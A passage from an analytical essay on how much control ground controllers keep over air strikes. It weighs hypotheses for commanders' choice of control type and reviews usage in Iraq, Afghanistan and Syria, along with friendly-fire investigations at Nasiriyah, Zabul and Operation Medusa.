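Commanders might also avoid a tier for reasons unrelated to the danger or the workload.

A commander may pass over the safer option to avoid blame. In an experiment reported in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), a player could take an unfair share of some money or hand the decision to a partner who also stood to gain. When the partner chose unfairly, the victims punished mainly the partner, and players handed over the decision three times as often if victims could punish. A commander might likewise prefer Type 3 because the crew then decides when to release. But under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, the ground commander formally stays responsible as long as the crew has passed on what it knows and has found the right target.

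Fear of blame could just as easily produce too much control. A bomb that hits a friendly patrol is plainly somebody's mistake, while people tend to blame the enemy for casualties during a delay. Ganjgal is a partial counterexample, since three officers were reprimanded for what they failed to do. People also don't always choose the option that would reduce their blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found that people who delegated a task fared better after a bad result if a machine had failed than if a person had, but they were no more willing to delegate to the machine.

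Research on organizations gives no single prediction either. Hall (2015), a review of work on accountability, notes that having to answer for decisions can weaken people's biases or strengthen them. *Do the Right Thing*, which used a simulated meeting of advertising staff, found that accountability could lead people to emphasize what was acceptable to those they answered to over what was most accurate. A controller might therefore play down a doubt about the target if the commander wants speed, or exaggerate it if the commander is cautious.

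Habit could lead a commander to pass over the safer option because accidents are rare. At the invented error rate of 0.004, a controller who clears 100 attacks under the looser tier has a 67 percent chance of never seeing a harmful error, and so of learning from experience that the looser tier does no harm. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found this kind of bias in the laboratory, where people who learned the odds from experience behaved as though rare events were rarer than they were. The bias was smaller when the rare event was also extreme, as ten deaths would be. People who read the odds instead tend to overreact to rare but serious outcomes, according to *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, which applies the research to police work. A staff officer with a table of risks might therefore be too strict about the same attack that a veteran controller treats too casually.

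Brady describes a habit that leads to more control. He writes that after decades of operations in the Middle East, controllers and crews feel they must read out and confirm the whole nine-line briefing even when nothing in the plan has changed.

A simpler hypothesis is that people use what they have practised in training. In the early 2000s, US ground controllers had to control at least 12 live weapon drops a year, and experienced controllers told RAND that they needed about 20 to be proficient. Controllers often took turns running set-piece attacks from a tower and rarely practised in joint exercises with the Army. Someone trained this way may well find it unfamiliar to give a blanket clearance in a confused battle. These figures are old, and the U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) now sets the minimum standards. It replaced a 2017 instruction,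 so if the two required different practice, a researcher could compare controllers who qualified before and after the change.

| Hypothesis | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected loss | Commanders loosen control as fire on their troops grows heavier, and tighten it when the fire slackens | They use the same tier however heavy the fire |
| Limited attention | Approvals get quicker and refusals rarer as requests per hour rise | Review time and refusals stay the same in busy and quiet hours |
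| Blame | Choices change after a well-known reprimand, although the danger has not changed | Choices stay the same when a different person becomes answerable |
| Habit | Controllers loosen control after a long run without accidents and tighten it after seeing one | Novices and veterans choose alike in the same situation |
| Training | Units favour the type they practise most and change after retraining | Units with different training choose alike |

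These comparisons would have to hold the weapons, weather and distance to friendly troops constant, which is seldom possible with combat records but easier in experiments. More than one hypothesis may also be true of the same person.

### Weak points of the model

The error rates are the hardest numbers to find. If the looser tier's rate in the example were 0.003 instead of 0.004, its loss at 0.002 casualties per minute would fall to 0.035, below the closer tier's. A commander could hardly detect a difference that small from records. In 1,000 attacks under each tier, we would expect two errors under the closer tier and four under the looser one, but the closer tier would have at least as many errors by chance about 27 percent of the time. Commanders probably also save closer control for the hardest attacks, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

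The formula also adds up harms too simply, treating one strike that hurts ten people as equal to ten strikes that hurt one person each. The Joint Chiefs warn that excessive harm to civilians can reduce public support and bring stricter rules of engagement, and those rules may slow help to other troops months later. The formula assumes a constant rate of casualties too, but an ambush may do most of its damage in the first minute, before any aircraft could arrive.

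The delay depends on staff work and equipment as well as the tier. Schaefer, writing in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, says that knowing who sits where in the air operations centre "can slice minutes off response times", because someone can tap a colleague on the shoulder when the phone is busy. If a commander finds close control too slow, the cause may therefore be how the staff works. Laser pointers and satellite positioning also save time by replacing much of the long verbal description that pilots once needed to find a target. If such improvements cut the closer tier's wait from six minutes to four, the break-even rate would double to 0.0055.

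Withdrawing may also be better than either tier. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan*, Brigadier General Steven Kwast says that troops fighting near civilians should disengage if they can. If withdrawing led to 0.03 expected casualties, it would be better than both tiers in the lighter-fire example, although the enemy would survive to fight again.

An enemy who escapes during a six-minute check may kill people the next day, and the model leaves out those deaths. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, describes a tension between wanting oversight and needing to decide faster than the enemy. A fuller model would include the deaths, which would favour looser control, but nobody can estimate them well, and an officer who already wanted a looser tier could choose whatever number justified it.

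## Which types of control were used in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria

No count has come to light of how often crews attacked under each type of control in Iraq, Afghanistan or Syria. Someone with the radio recordings could make one, because the controller names the type of control over the radio in every close air support attack. For training, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, charted new Air Force controllers' live training flights by type of control for 2017 to 2019. For combat, the evidence consists of a few totals that combine different kinds of mission, and accounts by people who were there or who interviewed those who were. This evidence shows that the usual type of control changed between 2003 and 2008, but not by how much.

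### Kill boxes on the road to Baghdad

Between 19 March and 18 April 2003, coalition aircraft struck 19,898 aim points in Iraq. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a set of statistics from the air headquarters, lists 15,592 of these, which it gives as 79 percent, under "kill box interdiction/close air support". Rebecca Grant wrote of these missions in Air & Space Forces Magazine in December 2008 that "much of this" was Type 3 control.

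Grant doesn't say how many attacks were Type 3, and the number is hard to work out because the Air Force put close air support and interdiction under one heading. Interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces before they can reach friendly troops, doesn't require a controller or a type of control, as close air support does. Most of the early sorties hit targets tens or hundreds of miles ahead of the advance. A pilot who destroyed a tank in an open kill box 150 kilometres from the nearest American had blanket permission to do so, but that wasn't Type 3 control as the manual defines it. Some form of blanket permission probably covered a large part of the month's attacks, and an unknown share of those were Type 3.

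The pace of the campaign helps to explain this. The Air Force's total comes to about 520 aim points a day, or one every three minutes, and most of them were far out of sight of any controller on the ground. The choice of weapons explains less, because nearly a third of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft and ships used were unguided, so a controller with a clear view would often have had good reason to use Type 1.

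Some commanders also controlled aircraft much more tightly than others. Ground commanders control all attacks short of a boundary called the fire support coordination line, which the land headquarters at first drew 140 kilometres ahead of friendly troops. According to RAND, the Army's V Corps treated every kill box short of that line as closed unless its own air support centre opened it, and the centre lacked the radios and staff to manage such a large area. The Marines, advancing on the other side of the Euphrates, drew a second line much closer to their troops and opened every kill box beyond it. RAND's researchers thought the Marines used aircraft more efficiently than V Corps.

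Benitez (2016), an F-15E weapons officer with more than 250 combat missions, writes in *How Afghanistan Distorted Close Air Support and Why it Matters* that under the Army's approach, crews could see targets short of the line but could not strike them, which gave enemy forces a refuge in the middle of the battlefield. He says the troops were advancing faster than staffs could move the line, so the staffs drew it far ahead and waited for the troops to catch up. If he is right, the tighter control had little to do with anyone's view of the danger to friendly troops, who were nowhere near most of those targets.

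Control was tighter close to the fighting, and for better reasons. The Third Infantry Division, which led the Army's advance, received 925 close air support sorties, while its parent corps sent 3,324 sorties to weaken the enemy further ahead. The division placed controllers forward with its brigades and, in its after-action report, credited this with quick clearance and "direct positive control of the aircraft". Troops under fire usually had aircraft available within five to ten minutes. Not every attack can have been Type 1 even there, since some controllers directed satellite-guided bombs onto enemies in direct contact when visibility was close to zero.

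Officers of the Third Infantry Division quarrelled with corps headquarters over who should control aircraft. The corps often had drone video of a target that the brigade on the ground could not see, and argued that this entitled it to run the attack. The division replied that the corps did not know where all the friendly troops were, and wanted one of its own controllers on the radio with the final say. It was less strict about its own attacks on enemy artillery. Under the air command's special instructions, a radar fix on a firing gun did not count as identification, so controllers had to talk each pilot through finding the gun by sight, and it might move before they finished. The division asked for permission to let crews bomb the radar's coordinates without seeing the target. Both requests are reasonable, but they show that how much control an officer considers sufficient can depend on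 who is exercising it.

### The return to separate clearances

By November 2004, when US and Iraqi forces attacked the city of Fallujah, controllers were clearing attacks one at a time. The Marine Corps historian Allison (2010), in *Lessons Learned*, reports that they mostly used Type 2. The jets flew above 9,000 feet, too high for pilots to pick out one brown building among thousands by eye. On the ground, buildings often blocked the controllers' view, or enemy fire forced them to keep their heads down. Pilots and controllers therefore worked from shared imagery and a common map of the city, which planners had taken to the squadrons' briefing rooms, including one on an aircraft carrier. One captain told pilots that they would be sent home if they did not have the map in the cockpit. With these aids, a controller could direct a bomb onto a building across the street.

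Type 1 was therefore largely impractical in Fallujah, and Type 2 seems to have worked well. Allison counts about 318 precision bombs and 391 rockets and missiles from aircraft, and no friendly-fire incidents. This record rules out a very high error rate but not a moderately high one. If one bomb in 100 hit friendly troops, there would still be about a 4 percent chance of dropping 318 bombs without hitting any. Most civilians had also left the city before the battle, which made strikes on civilians less likely.

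By 2008, the pattern of the invasion had reversed. Controllers in Iraq and Afghanistan relied heavily on Types 1 and 2, and blanket clearance had become very rare, "especially in Iraq, where it's so dense", according to Master Sergeant Thomas Gorski, who taught controllers in Nevada. In a populated area, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "You really want control". This was his impression rather than a count, but he was in regular contact with working controllers, and nobody seems to have contradicted him.

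Gorski's reason is sound, because a crew free to attack whatever it finds in an area is much more likely to kill the wrong people when insurgents live among civilians than when it is hunting tanks in a desert. The speed of Type 3 also mattered less than it had during the invasion, because crews were dropping far fewer bombs, and a crew that drops one bomb on one house gains nothing from permission to drop four more. The magazine gives a figure of 371 bombs for both countries in 2004, or about one a day. That is hard to reconcile with 318 in Fallujah alone, and it probably leaves out Marine aircraft. But even five times that number would be tiny compared with 520 aim points a day.

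A change in how the Air Force classified missions probably explains part of the reversal too. After the invasion, it stopped recording interdiction as a separate mission in these wars, and by 2008 it classed virtually every fighter and bomber sortie in the region as close air support, including long patrols that dropped no weapons. An attack that would have counted as interdiction in 2003, with no controller or type of control, now counted as close air support and had a controller and a type of control.

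Commanders in Afghanistan later tightened the rules on whether to strike at all. In *The JTAC Imperative* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013), controllers in eastern Afghanistan said they had learned to take an "extra five minutes" to assess a target. One complained that the rules had spared hundreds of enemy fighters. He may be right, but he did not estimate how many civilians the rules had also spared, and without that estimate it is impossible to tell whether the control was excessive.

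### From the front line to the operations centre

While blanket clearance was disappearing, Type 1 control was becoming harder to use because controllers had moved. The Third Infantry Division had placed them in forward positions in 2003, but by 2008 ground commanders often wanted the controller in the tactical operations centre, the headquarters from which a unit directs its operations.

The main reason was that there were too few controllers. Controllers told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2008 that there were fewer than 500, and the Nevada school trained 120 a year. It could not easily train more because it had no aircraft of its own and depended on sorties flown for other exercises. According to Benitez, the number of controllers almost doubled between 2001 and 2009, and the US military needed twice as many again. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force increased its controllers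 in Afghanistan from 53 to 134 as air attacks there rose to a record 1,000 in one October, and that they were spending nearly as much time deployed as at home. During the 2010 surge, coalition troops occupied more than 400 bases in Afghanistan.

Even the Air Force's plans had never provided enough air-control teams for every unit. Before the Army's reorganization of the 2000s, the plans gave an armoured or mechanized brigade enough two-person teams for about a third of its companies, and a light infantry brigade enough for two-thirds, according to RAND. Even if every team had gone forward, most tank companies would have had nobody qualified to watch an aircraft line up for its attack.

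A controller at headquarters can help with two or more fights at once, while one who is out with a platoon can help only that platoon and may know much less about what is going on elsewhere. The controller with the platoon is also in more danger, and if he or she is shot, the troops may lose their air support when they need it most. Working from headquarters became practical because aircraft could send live video to a laptop on the ground, satellite radios worked across mountains, and the Army trained soldiers as joint fires observers, who pass target information back to headquarters while the controller keeps the final decision.

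Gorski said that a lot of controllers "really hate staying back", which is some evidence against the idea that operators avoid Type 1 out of concern for their own safety. Some controllers still went forward with troops. Special operations units and Army Rangers were small enough to have a controller at every objective. As late as 2013, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on an Air Force controller walking with a scout platoon on a raid before dawn in Khost province, although by then 12 people covered three provinces where 40 airmen had worked in 2004.

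The controllers who did move could no longer use Type 1, because video on a laptop does not satisfy its rules. A commander who kept the controller at headquarters therefore ruled out Type 1 for the whole operation before anyone had found a target. This is the clearest case in these wars of people passing over the closest tier of control, but the commander was deciding where to put a scarce specialist, not choosing Type 2 over Type 1 for a particular attack.

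It is unclear whether the troops were less safe as a result. They gained someone with video, a map and time to think, but lost a person who could notice a jet pointing the wrong way and who knew from experience which wall the squad was behind. For satellite-guided bombs, losing the check on the jet's direction mattered little, but losing the knowledge of where the squad was could be serious, as the Third Infantry Division had pointed out to its corps.

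### RAND's proposal to divide the controller's job

Researchers at RAND had recommended something like this arrangement in 2005. They estimated that the Army had needed 292 two-person controller teams around 2000, and that it might want more than 650 by 2007 if every company in its new, more scattered brigades got one. Adding a team for each Special Forces detachment would bring the total close to 900. They doubted that the Air Force could train so many people without lowering its standards, and expected platoons would soon ask for controllers too.

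The proposal to let ground units find their own targets depended on putting the controller at battalion headquarters. A platoon under fire would measure the enemy's position with a laser rangefinder and send it back, with a picture if possible. The controller and the officer who coordinates the battalion's artillery would check that no friendly troops or civilians appeared to be there and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. The controller would then choose the weapon and the direction of approach, pass these to an aircraft, and clear it to release as it began its run. The aircrew would also check the target with the aircraft's sensors. This is Type 2 control in the manual's terms, because three sets of people would check the target but nobody would be required to see both the target and the attacking aircraft.

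The plan depends on the battalion knowing where its own soldiers are. RAND's researchers recognized that a shared computer map would lag behind moving troops. They wanted aircraft to pick up signals directly from the nearest friendly units, or to detect radar tags on vehicles and perhaps on individual soldiers, and they called such equipment essential. Without it, the controller at battalion headquarters would be much like the corps staff in 2003, able to see the target well but not the people around it. The Air Force paid for the study and had an interest in its conclusion, because the alternative would have required it to supply hundreds of extra controllers. But the shortage of controllers was real, and Benitez's figures for 2009 suggest that RAND was right to expect it to last.

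RAND also recommended using no terminal control outside the area of close combat, which would normally extend to the range of the ground force's own artillery, about 30 to 40 kilometres. Beyond that line, an air commander would attack enemy forces in support of the ground plan, without a controller clearing each aircraft.

### Forty kilometres from friendly troops

The convoy Brady described, from the war against Islamic State, was at or beyond the edge of that area. The controllers nevertheless ordered the crew to drop single satellite-guided bombs 30 seconds apart under Type 2 control, with clearance to come on the final run. Brady wrote in 2020 that such strikes were becoming more common.

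Brady blames how US and European doctrine classifies air attacks. Officers have only two categories for attacks on an enemy army, interdiction and close air support, and in practice they treat every attack inside the ground commander's area as close air support. In recent exercises that area often reached 30 to 40 kilometres beyond the front. He also thinks the procedures suit artillery better than aircraft. A gun crew has to wait for a request because it fires at coordinates somebody else supplies, but an aircrew can usually find a target and aim at it unaided. To let crews use that ability, Brady would have commanders brief attacks in advance and clear them under Type 3, or open areas with specific restrictions. Controllers would go back to clearing individual attacks if a target appeared outside those areas or the situation on the ground changed.

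On friendly fire, Brady is surely right about the convoy. But his article also contains a reason for the ground commander to stay involved. A strike can wreck a road that the army needs next week, or kill civilians whose relatives then join the enemy, and Brady describes the commander who approves a strike as "buying" its effects. That is a good argument for requiring approval of the target, but a much weaker one for requiring approval of every bomb, because a controller at the other end of a satellite link can learn very little in the 30 seconds between releases. Under Type 3, the same controller could still call "abort" if a civilian car joined the column.

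The United States had few troops on the ground in Iraq and Syria at the time, and Benitez writes that some controllers were 100 miles from the attacks they controlled, while others were in a different hemisphere. They received reports piecemeal, for example from an operator attached to Kurdish forces. A commander with second-hand information has good reason to keep control of the decision. But if the first report is wrong about who is in the trucks, clearing the second and third bombs separately will not correct the error unless someone also rechecks the report.

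Benitez's main complaint is about Afghanistan, where he served every year from 2009 to 2011. The Army might spend a week or more planning an operation, but the aircrews supporting it often learned of it when they were already in the air. Crews flew different missions from the ones they had prepared for, sometimes with several changes before they arrived, and a single flight might support three or four operations for an hour or two each. He estimates that crews had been briefed on the operation in fewer than 20 percent of close air support sorties. The other crews had to work out over the radio where the friendly troops were and what their commander intended, often after the shooting had started. Attack helicopters might be supporting the same unit on a different frequency.

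Benitez adds that almost every report on an air strike that killed civilians or friendly troops in Afghanistan describes an unbriefed crew reacting to events. But if more than 80 percent of sorties were unbriefed, we would expect more than 80 percent of the accidents to involve unbriefed crews even if briefings made no difference. To show that briefings help, he would need the accident rates for briefed and unbriefed crews. It is still plausible that a crew that has to learn everything in ten minutes makes more mistakes than one that has studied the plan.

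Brady cites Benitez in arguing that air support became too reactive, but the two airmen disagree about the remedy. Benitez wants pilots, artillery officers and ground commanders to plan operations together. For targets in the zone between close air support and interdiction, he wants controllers to keep using the familiar close air support procedures, much as happened with Brady's convoy. Brady would give the crew more freedom in that zone.

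Brady's remedy probably depends on Benitez's. A blanket clearance takes more preparation than a separate one, because the controller has to get the area, times and kinds of target right before the first release, and the crew has to understand them. A crew that has just arrived over an unfamiliar area without a briefing cannot accept Type 3, so the controller has to settle each attack by radio. The heavy use of Type 2 may therefore owe much to shortages of controllers and aircraft. Many of the few controllers worked from headquarters and could not use Type 1, and with too few aircraft, crews seldom knew the plan well enough for Type 3. Neither shortage explains why controllers cleared bombs one by one on a convoy 40 kilometres from friendly troops. Brady's explanation that people went on doing what years of war had taught them is more convincing in that case.

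## Investigations of air strikes that hit friendly troops

Investigators have reconstructed some air strikes on friendly troops minute by minute, so we can ask whether closer control was available, whether anyone considered it, and whether it would have saved lives. Near Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, a controller gave A-10 attack jets a blanket clearance, and they attacked a company of US Marines. In Zabul province, Afghanistan, in 2014, a controller cleared one particular attack by a B-1B bomber, which killed five US soldiers and an Afghan soldier. The type of control differed, but both controllers were wrong about where their own troops were.

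### Nasiriyah, 23 March 2003

On the fourth day of the invasion, a Marine battalion had to seize two bridges on the eastern side of Nasiriyah, one over the Euphrates and one over the Saddam Canal, four kilometres further north. Company B was to lead. According to Marine Corps University's official history, *An-Nasiriyah*, the company crossed the Euphrates and turned east to avoid the main road, but its vehicles sank into the mud. Company C crossed later, saw no sign of Company B and assumed it had gone straight on. Company C therefore drove up the main road under heavy fire, crossed the canal and dismounted on the far side, ahead of everyone else.

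At about 1 p.m., Company C's commander briefly reached the battalion commander by radio and reported that he had the northern bridge, but they then lost contact again. Nobody in Company B heard the report, including Captain Dennis Santare, the controller with that company. Company C had no controller, because the battalion had only two for its three rifle companies.

Company B was fighting through the streets south of the canal and taking heavy fire from the north. The battalion's air officer, whose own radios barely worked, told Santare to call for aircraft on the emergency frequency, and two A-10s from the Pennsylvania Air National Guard answered. The pilots reported vehicles north of the canal. When Santare asked, Company B's commander said his company was still the leading unit. Santare and the pilots could all see smoke north of the bridge, which came from one of Company C's vehicles,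 and they used it as a reference point.

Santare could see neither the jets nor their targets. He used Type 3 control, clearing the pilots to attack anything north of the canal. The battalion's order for the operation prohibited Type 3 without the battalion commander's clearance, which Santare did not have. He later said, "I felt that if I did not act, Marines would die." He would have preferred Type 1, or failing that Type 2, but he thought it would take a very long time to reach the battalion commander, if he could reach him at all.

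Santare could have kept closer control than Type 3, at least by requiring a separate clearance for each pass. Marine Corps University describes Type 3 as control by someone who can see neither the aircraft nor the target, but the close air support manual also allows Type 2 in that situation if someone else can see the target. The A-10 pilots could see the vehicles, although anti-aircraft fire kept the pilots too high to recognize them easily.

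It probably wouldn't have helped, because Santare made several decisions that afternoon and got them wrong for the same reason. After the first attacks, four of Company C's vehicles drove south across the bridge with dead and wounded aboard. The pilots reported armoured vehicles heading into the city, and Santare approved an attack because intelligence had warned of an Iraqi armoured column. The pilots later told investigators that he had instructed them not to let the vehicles cross the bridge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle*. At another point Santare thought he saw American Humvees ahead and called off the jets. He asked again whether Company B was in the lead, was told again that it was, and cleared the jets to resume.

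He was trying to be careful, but the person he asked knew no more than he did. Suppose, for illustration, that one check catches a false belief half the time. Three independent checks would then miss it one time in eight, while asking the same misinformed officer three times would miss it about as often as asking once.

Type 1 control would have prevented the attack, because Santare could not see the target and so could not have cleared the jets to fire. Obeying the battalion's order would also have prevented it. The investigating board at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, called his violation of that order the direct cause. It reasoned that if he had reached the battalion commander, he would have learned where Company C was, and if he had failed to reach him, the jets would not have attacked. This reasoning is sound, but the protection comes from consulting someone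 better informed or from having no air strike, not from clearing each pass separately. The board's argument also doesn't account for what Company B would have suffered without the jets. Helicopters were already supporting the company, but Santare had good reason to think it needed more air support.

Marine Corps University concludes that ground forces should not use Type 3 when communications are bad. This seems right, because a controller who gives a blanket clearance must be able to withdraw it. Company C's Marines fired red flares, the signal to cease fire, but the pilots did not recognize them. A lieutenant eventually found a radio with a ten-foot antenna and reported the attack, but the message apparently went through regimental headquarters before it reached Santare. According to the Los Angeles Times, the air attacks lasted about 15 minutes. The history's claim that Type 3 gives clearance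 without positive identification of the target is less convincing, since the manual sets the same standard of target information for Type 3 as for Type 2.

### What investigators could say about the deaths

Eighteen Marines died at Nasiriyah that day. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) gives the official conclusion that enemy fire killed eight of them and that the cause of the other ten deaths is undetermined.

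Company C was under Iraqi mortar, rocket and machine-gun fire when the jets arrived, and its Marines at first took the American bombs for mortar rounds. Nine men died in the back of C208, a vehicle carrying wounded. Investigators could conclude from the wreckage and remains only that both Iraqi rockets and American aircraft had hit it. C208 was probably in the column that drove south. If so, the largest single loss of the day involved an attack that Santare had specifically approved.

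The jets had gun cameras, but the father of one dead Marine told the Los Angeles Times that officials had said someone accidentally recorded over the film. The Southeast Missourian's *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident* quotes an official finding that the lack of video "did hamper investigative efforts".

The board also revised its conclusions, which had earlier attributed more of the casualties to friendly fire. At least eight Marines testified that they had seen comrades hit as an A-10 attacked. The U.S. Air Force summary says that friendly fire conclusively hit one of 17 wounded Marines, but the board's later memorandum, as Marine Corps University reports it, attributes the wounds of 15 of them to a combination of friendly and enemy fire. By the official findings, the A-10s killed anywhere from none to ten of the Marines, though the eyewitness accounts make it hard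 to believe that they killed none.

### Zabul, 9 June 2014

A US Special Forces team and Afghan soldiers had finished searching a valley in Zabul and were preparing to leave by helicopter. The main source for what followed is U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014), released with names and many other details blacked out. A B-1B arrived at 7:15 p.m. to watch over the departure and circled about 12,000 feet above the ground. The controller gave its crew the positions of three friendly groups. He and the ground commander were with one of them, more than a kilometre from the group that came under fire about half an hour later.

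The group under fire was in low ground, and its sergeant sent some of the soldiers up a nearby ridge to shoot back from a better position. One leader learned by radio that they had moved, but the news did not properly reach the controller or the ground commander, according to findings quoted in Military Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014). Both believed the whole group was still at the bottom of the hill.

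The bomber's crew saw muzzle flashes on the ridge, about 150 metres from the position they had for the group. The controller told them that only friendly troops were wearing infrared strobes, which are flashing lights invisible to the naked eye, so anyone on the ridge without one was an enemy. He asked whether the crew could see any strobes. They could not, and everyone took this as confirmation that the muzzle flashes came from the enemy.

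At least one soldier on the ridge had a working strobe on his helmet, but the bomber's crew could not have seen it from where they were. The strobes shine at wavelengths of 0.81 to 0.91 microns, and the bomber's targeting pod detects infrared markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 microns. The pilots' night-vision goggles can pick up strobes only within about 7,000 metres, and the bomber was more than 8,000 metres away.

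The official transcript lists the type of control as "not heard", but it was almost certainly Type 2. The crew gave up one pass because they could not reach the controller for clearance, which they would not have needed under Type 3. They released the bombs only after another aircraft had relayed the words "cleared hot". Type 1 would have required the controller to see both the bomber and the ridge, at night and across hilly ground.

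### Why approving the attack did not stop it

In the attack briefing, at 8:01 p.m., the controller said that the nearest friendly troops were 300 metres west of the target. He had earlier given a position about 150 metres southeast of it, which the crew still had on their targeting pod's screen. He later told investigators that the 300-metre figure was a mistake. Six minutes after the briefing, someone asked him to confirm the figure, and he replied that all friendly troops were 300 metres west with their strobes on. Nobody mentioned that this contradicted the earlier position. One of the bomber's weapons officers, quoted by The Washington Times (2014), said that with such poor radio contact he was not going to "waste precious time questioning the information".

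The attack should also have triggered the "danger close" procedure. The controller knew it applied within 300 metres, but believed he could reduce the limit to 100 metres if the troops took cover. Nobody declared danger close. If the controller had asked for the commander's initials, as the procedure requires, the two of them might have talked about where everyone was.

The ground commander approved the target, the controller cleared the release, and the crew aimed at muzzle flashes, but all three relied on the same inference from the missing strobes. A fourth approval would have added little protection unless the person giving it knew about the move to the ridge or understood the pod's limits.

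Haste doesn't explain the error, because about 21 minutes passed between the briefing and the impact. The crew abandoned three passes, first because they started with the wrong attack procedure, then because they entered data incorrectly, and then because they could not reach the controller. The people involved had time to ask the group under fire for a head count, but they spent it on radio and weapon problems. Delay helps only if someone uses it to look for mistakes, and here it probably made the loss worse. Near the end of the wait, the sergeant left his strobe on a pack to mark the low ground and climbed the ridge to join his men, where he died with them.

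It isn't clear that the attack was still necessary by then. U.S. Central Command judged that the ground commander reasonably believed his troops were under attack, but it was unsure whether they were still taking "effective fire" when the bombs fell. The Washington Times reported that members of the Special Forces team told investigators there were two or three attackers, while two other soldiers thought there was only one. Holding the bombs until someone had accounted for every soldier might have put the troops in very little additional danger.

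The readback, which is very important for satellite-guided bombs, also failed. The crew entered one coordinate incorrectly, the relayed readback repeated the wrong value, and the controller did not notice until investigators told him. The error made no difference, since one bomb hit the briefed point and the other landed eight metres away.

Nothing in the released findings suggests that anyone considered Type 1 control, which was hardly practical because watching the bomber's path would not have shown where its guided bombs were going. Seeing the ridge might have saved the soldiers, because several of the men who stayed below could see the strobe at the top. A controller standing with those men would probably have known whose muzzle flashes they were, even without using Type 1. Commanders accepted that controllers would lack this kind of view when they moved them back to headquarters.

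Supporters of the A-10 blamed the choice of aircraft. William Smith, a retired A-10 officer campaigning to keep the jet in service, told The Washington Times he had no doubt an A-10 pilot would have seen the strobes. An Air Force spokesman said the pilot might have. The B-1B's crew had asked to fly lower, but the controller refused because a drone was using that airspace. Flying lower would not have been enough by itself, because a circle with a five-mile radius keeps an aircraft about 8,000 metres from the centre at any height. The crew would have needed a tighter circle or a different aircraft.

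### A pilot's error in Operation Medusa

On 4 September 2006, during a NATO offensive in Afghanistan called Operation Medusa, an American A-10 pilot fired on Canadian soldiers, killing Private Mark Graham and injuring 36 others. A Canadian board found that the pilot had mistaken a garbage fire at the Canadians' position for his target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The light was changing at daybreak, and he had not verified the target through his targeting pod and head-up display.

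Type 1 control has a better chance of catching this sort of error, because an A-10's gun fires roughly where the aircraft is pointing. A controller with a clear view might have seen the jet line up on the wrong place and called "abort", though he would have had only seconds to do it. The magazine doesn't report which type of control was used or whether the controller considered another, so we can't tell whether this safeguard was available. The pilot could already have taken a second look through his own instruments, which would have been easier.

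### Failures without a count of successes

Cases like these are a poor basis for ranking the types of control by danger. In another invented example, controllers clear 9,000 attacks under Type 2 and 1,000 under Type 3, and three Type 2 attacks and one Type 3 attack hit friendly troops. Three-quarters of the investigations would then concern Type 2, even though Type 3 was three times as dangerous per attack. Nobody could discover this from the four investigations alone. The same problem affects investigations of air-defence crews that shoot down their own side's aircraft.

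In the argument over the B-1B, the Air Force spokesman told The Washington Times that Zabul was the first recorded case of the bomber killing friendly troops in 13 years of close air support in Afghanistan. Central Command said that B-1Bs had flown a little more than 10 percent of such missions there since 2006. Neither figure shows how often the bombers released weapons, so we cannot calculate an error rate for the aircraft or for any type of control. Recordings of uneventful attacks could supply that count, but they would also have gaps. Even the investigators of the Zabul strike, which killed six soldiers, could not hear which type of control the controller had announced.

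Official casualty figures are hard to compare across wars. CBS News' *Friendly Fire Marred Iraq 'Battle'* reports that friendly fire hit about 17 percent of the Americans killed or wounded in the 1991 Gulf War, compared with an estimated 2 percent in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. The older figure may be an undercount, but the share would also rise if the enemy caused fewer casualties. If friendly fire causes 20 casualties in each of two wars, it accounts for 2 percent of the total where the enemy causes 980 and 17 percent where the enemy causes 98.

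Hindsight makes the clues look more obvious than they were. Anyone who knows that there were Americans on the ridge in Zabul will notice that 150 metres southeast had become 300 metres west. U.S. Central Command also listed warning signs from before the mission: it was the controller's first mission with this team, the team had missed its collective training in close air support, and one man, whose name is blacked out, had dropped no bombs on his previous 21 missions. These may well have contributed, but plenty of uneventful missions, which nobody investigated, probably also had a new controller or a team short of training.

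The mistaken belief that the targeting pod could detect strobes is stronger evidence, because investigators also found it among other aviators, other controllers and many ground units. Some earlier crews had probably relied on the same useless check and hit the right target anyway, so they would have had no reason to doubt it. Once investigators understood the problem, the military warned aircrews, 12 days after the strike. Investigations are much better at finding a hidden fault of this kind than at estimating how often a type of control fails.

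Investigations also tend to look for a broken rule or a person at fault. Salon's *Friendly fire* (2004) reported that many in the ranks distrusted the Nasiriyah findings because they singled out one controller, Santare. That criticism is a little unfair to the board, which praised Santare's bravery, and to the published summary, which also mentioned bad communications and a changed battle plan. But if Santare had obeyed the order and Company B had lost ten men while waiting, no friendly-fire board would have examined his decision. Deaths during a delay do sometimes lead to an inquiry, as at Ganjgal.

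Mistakes that kill civilians are easier to miss than those that kill friendly troops. Ten seconds after the bombs hit the ridge in Zabul, a voice on the radio said "good hit, good hit". The mistake came to light because soldiers at the bottom of the hill said the bombs had landed on "our hill" and the team could work out who was missing. Searchers then spent nearly three hours looking for remains, and a military medical examiner identified all six men. If six Afghan villagers had died there instead, nobody on the radio would have noticed they were missing, and the crew might have flown home believing they had killed six insurgents.

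## Air-defence systems with selectable firing modes

An air-defence crew that waits to identify an approaching aircraft or missile may be killed by it, whereas a controller in close air support who has doubts can usually send the aircraft around for another pass. Armed forces have therefore bought air-defence weapons that can fire by themselves, and they let people choose how far to use that ability.

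Two separate choices determine whether an air-defence system fires. One is the weapons control status, a commander's order on what crews may shoot at. The other is the system's firing mode, which determines whether a person has to approve each launch.

### The order and the mode

| Weapons control status | What crews may fire at | An aircraft nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order | Crews leave it alone |
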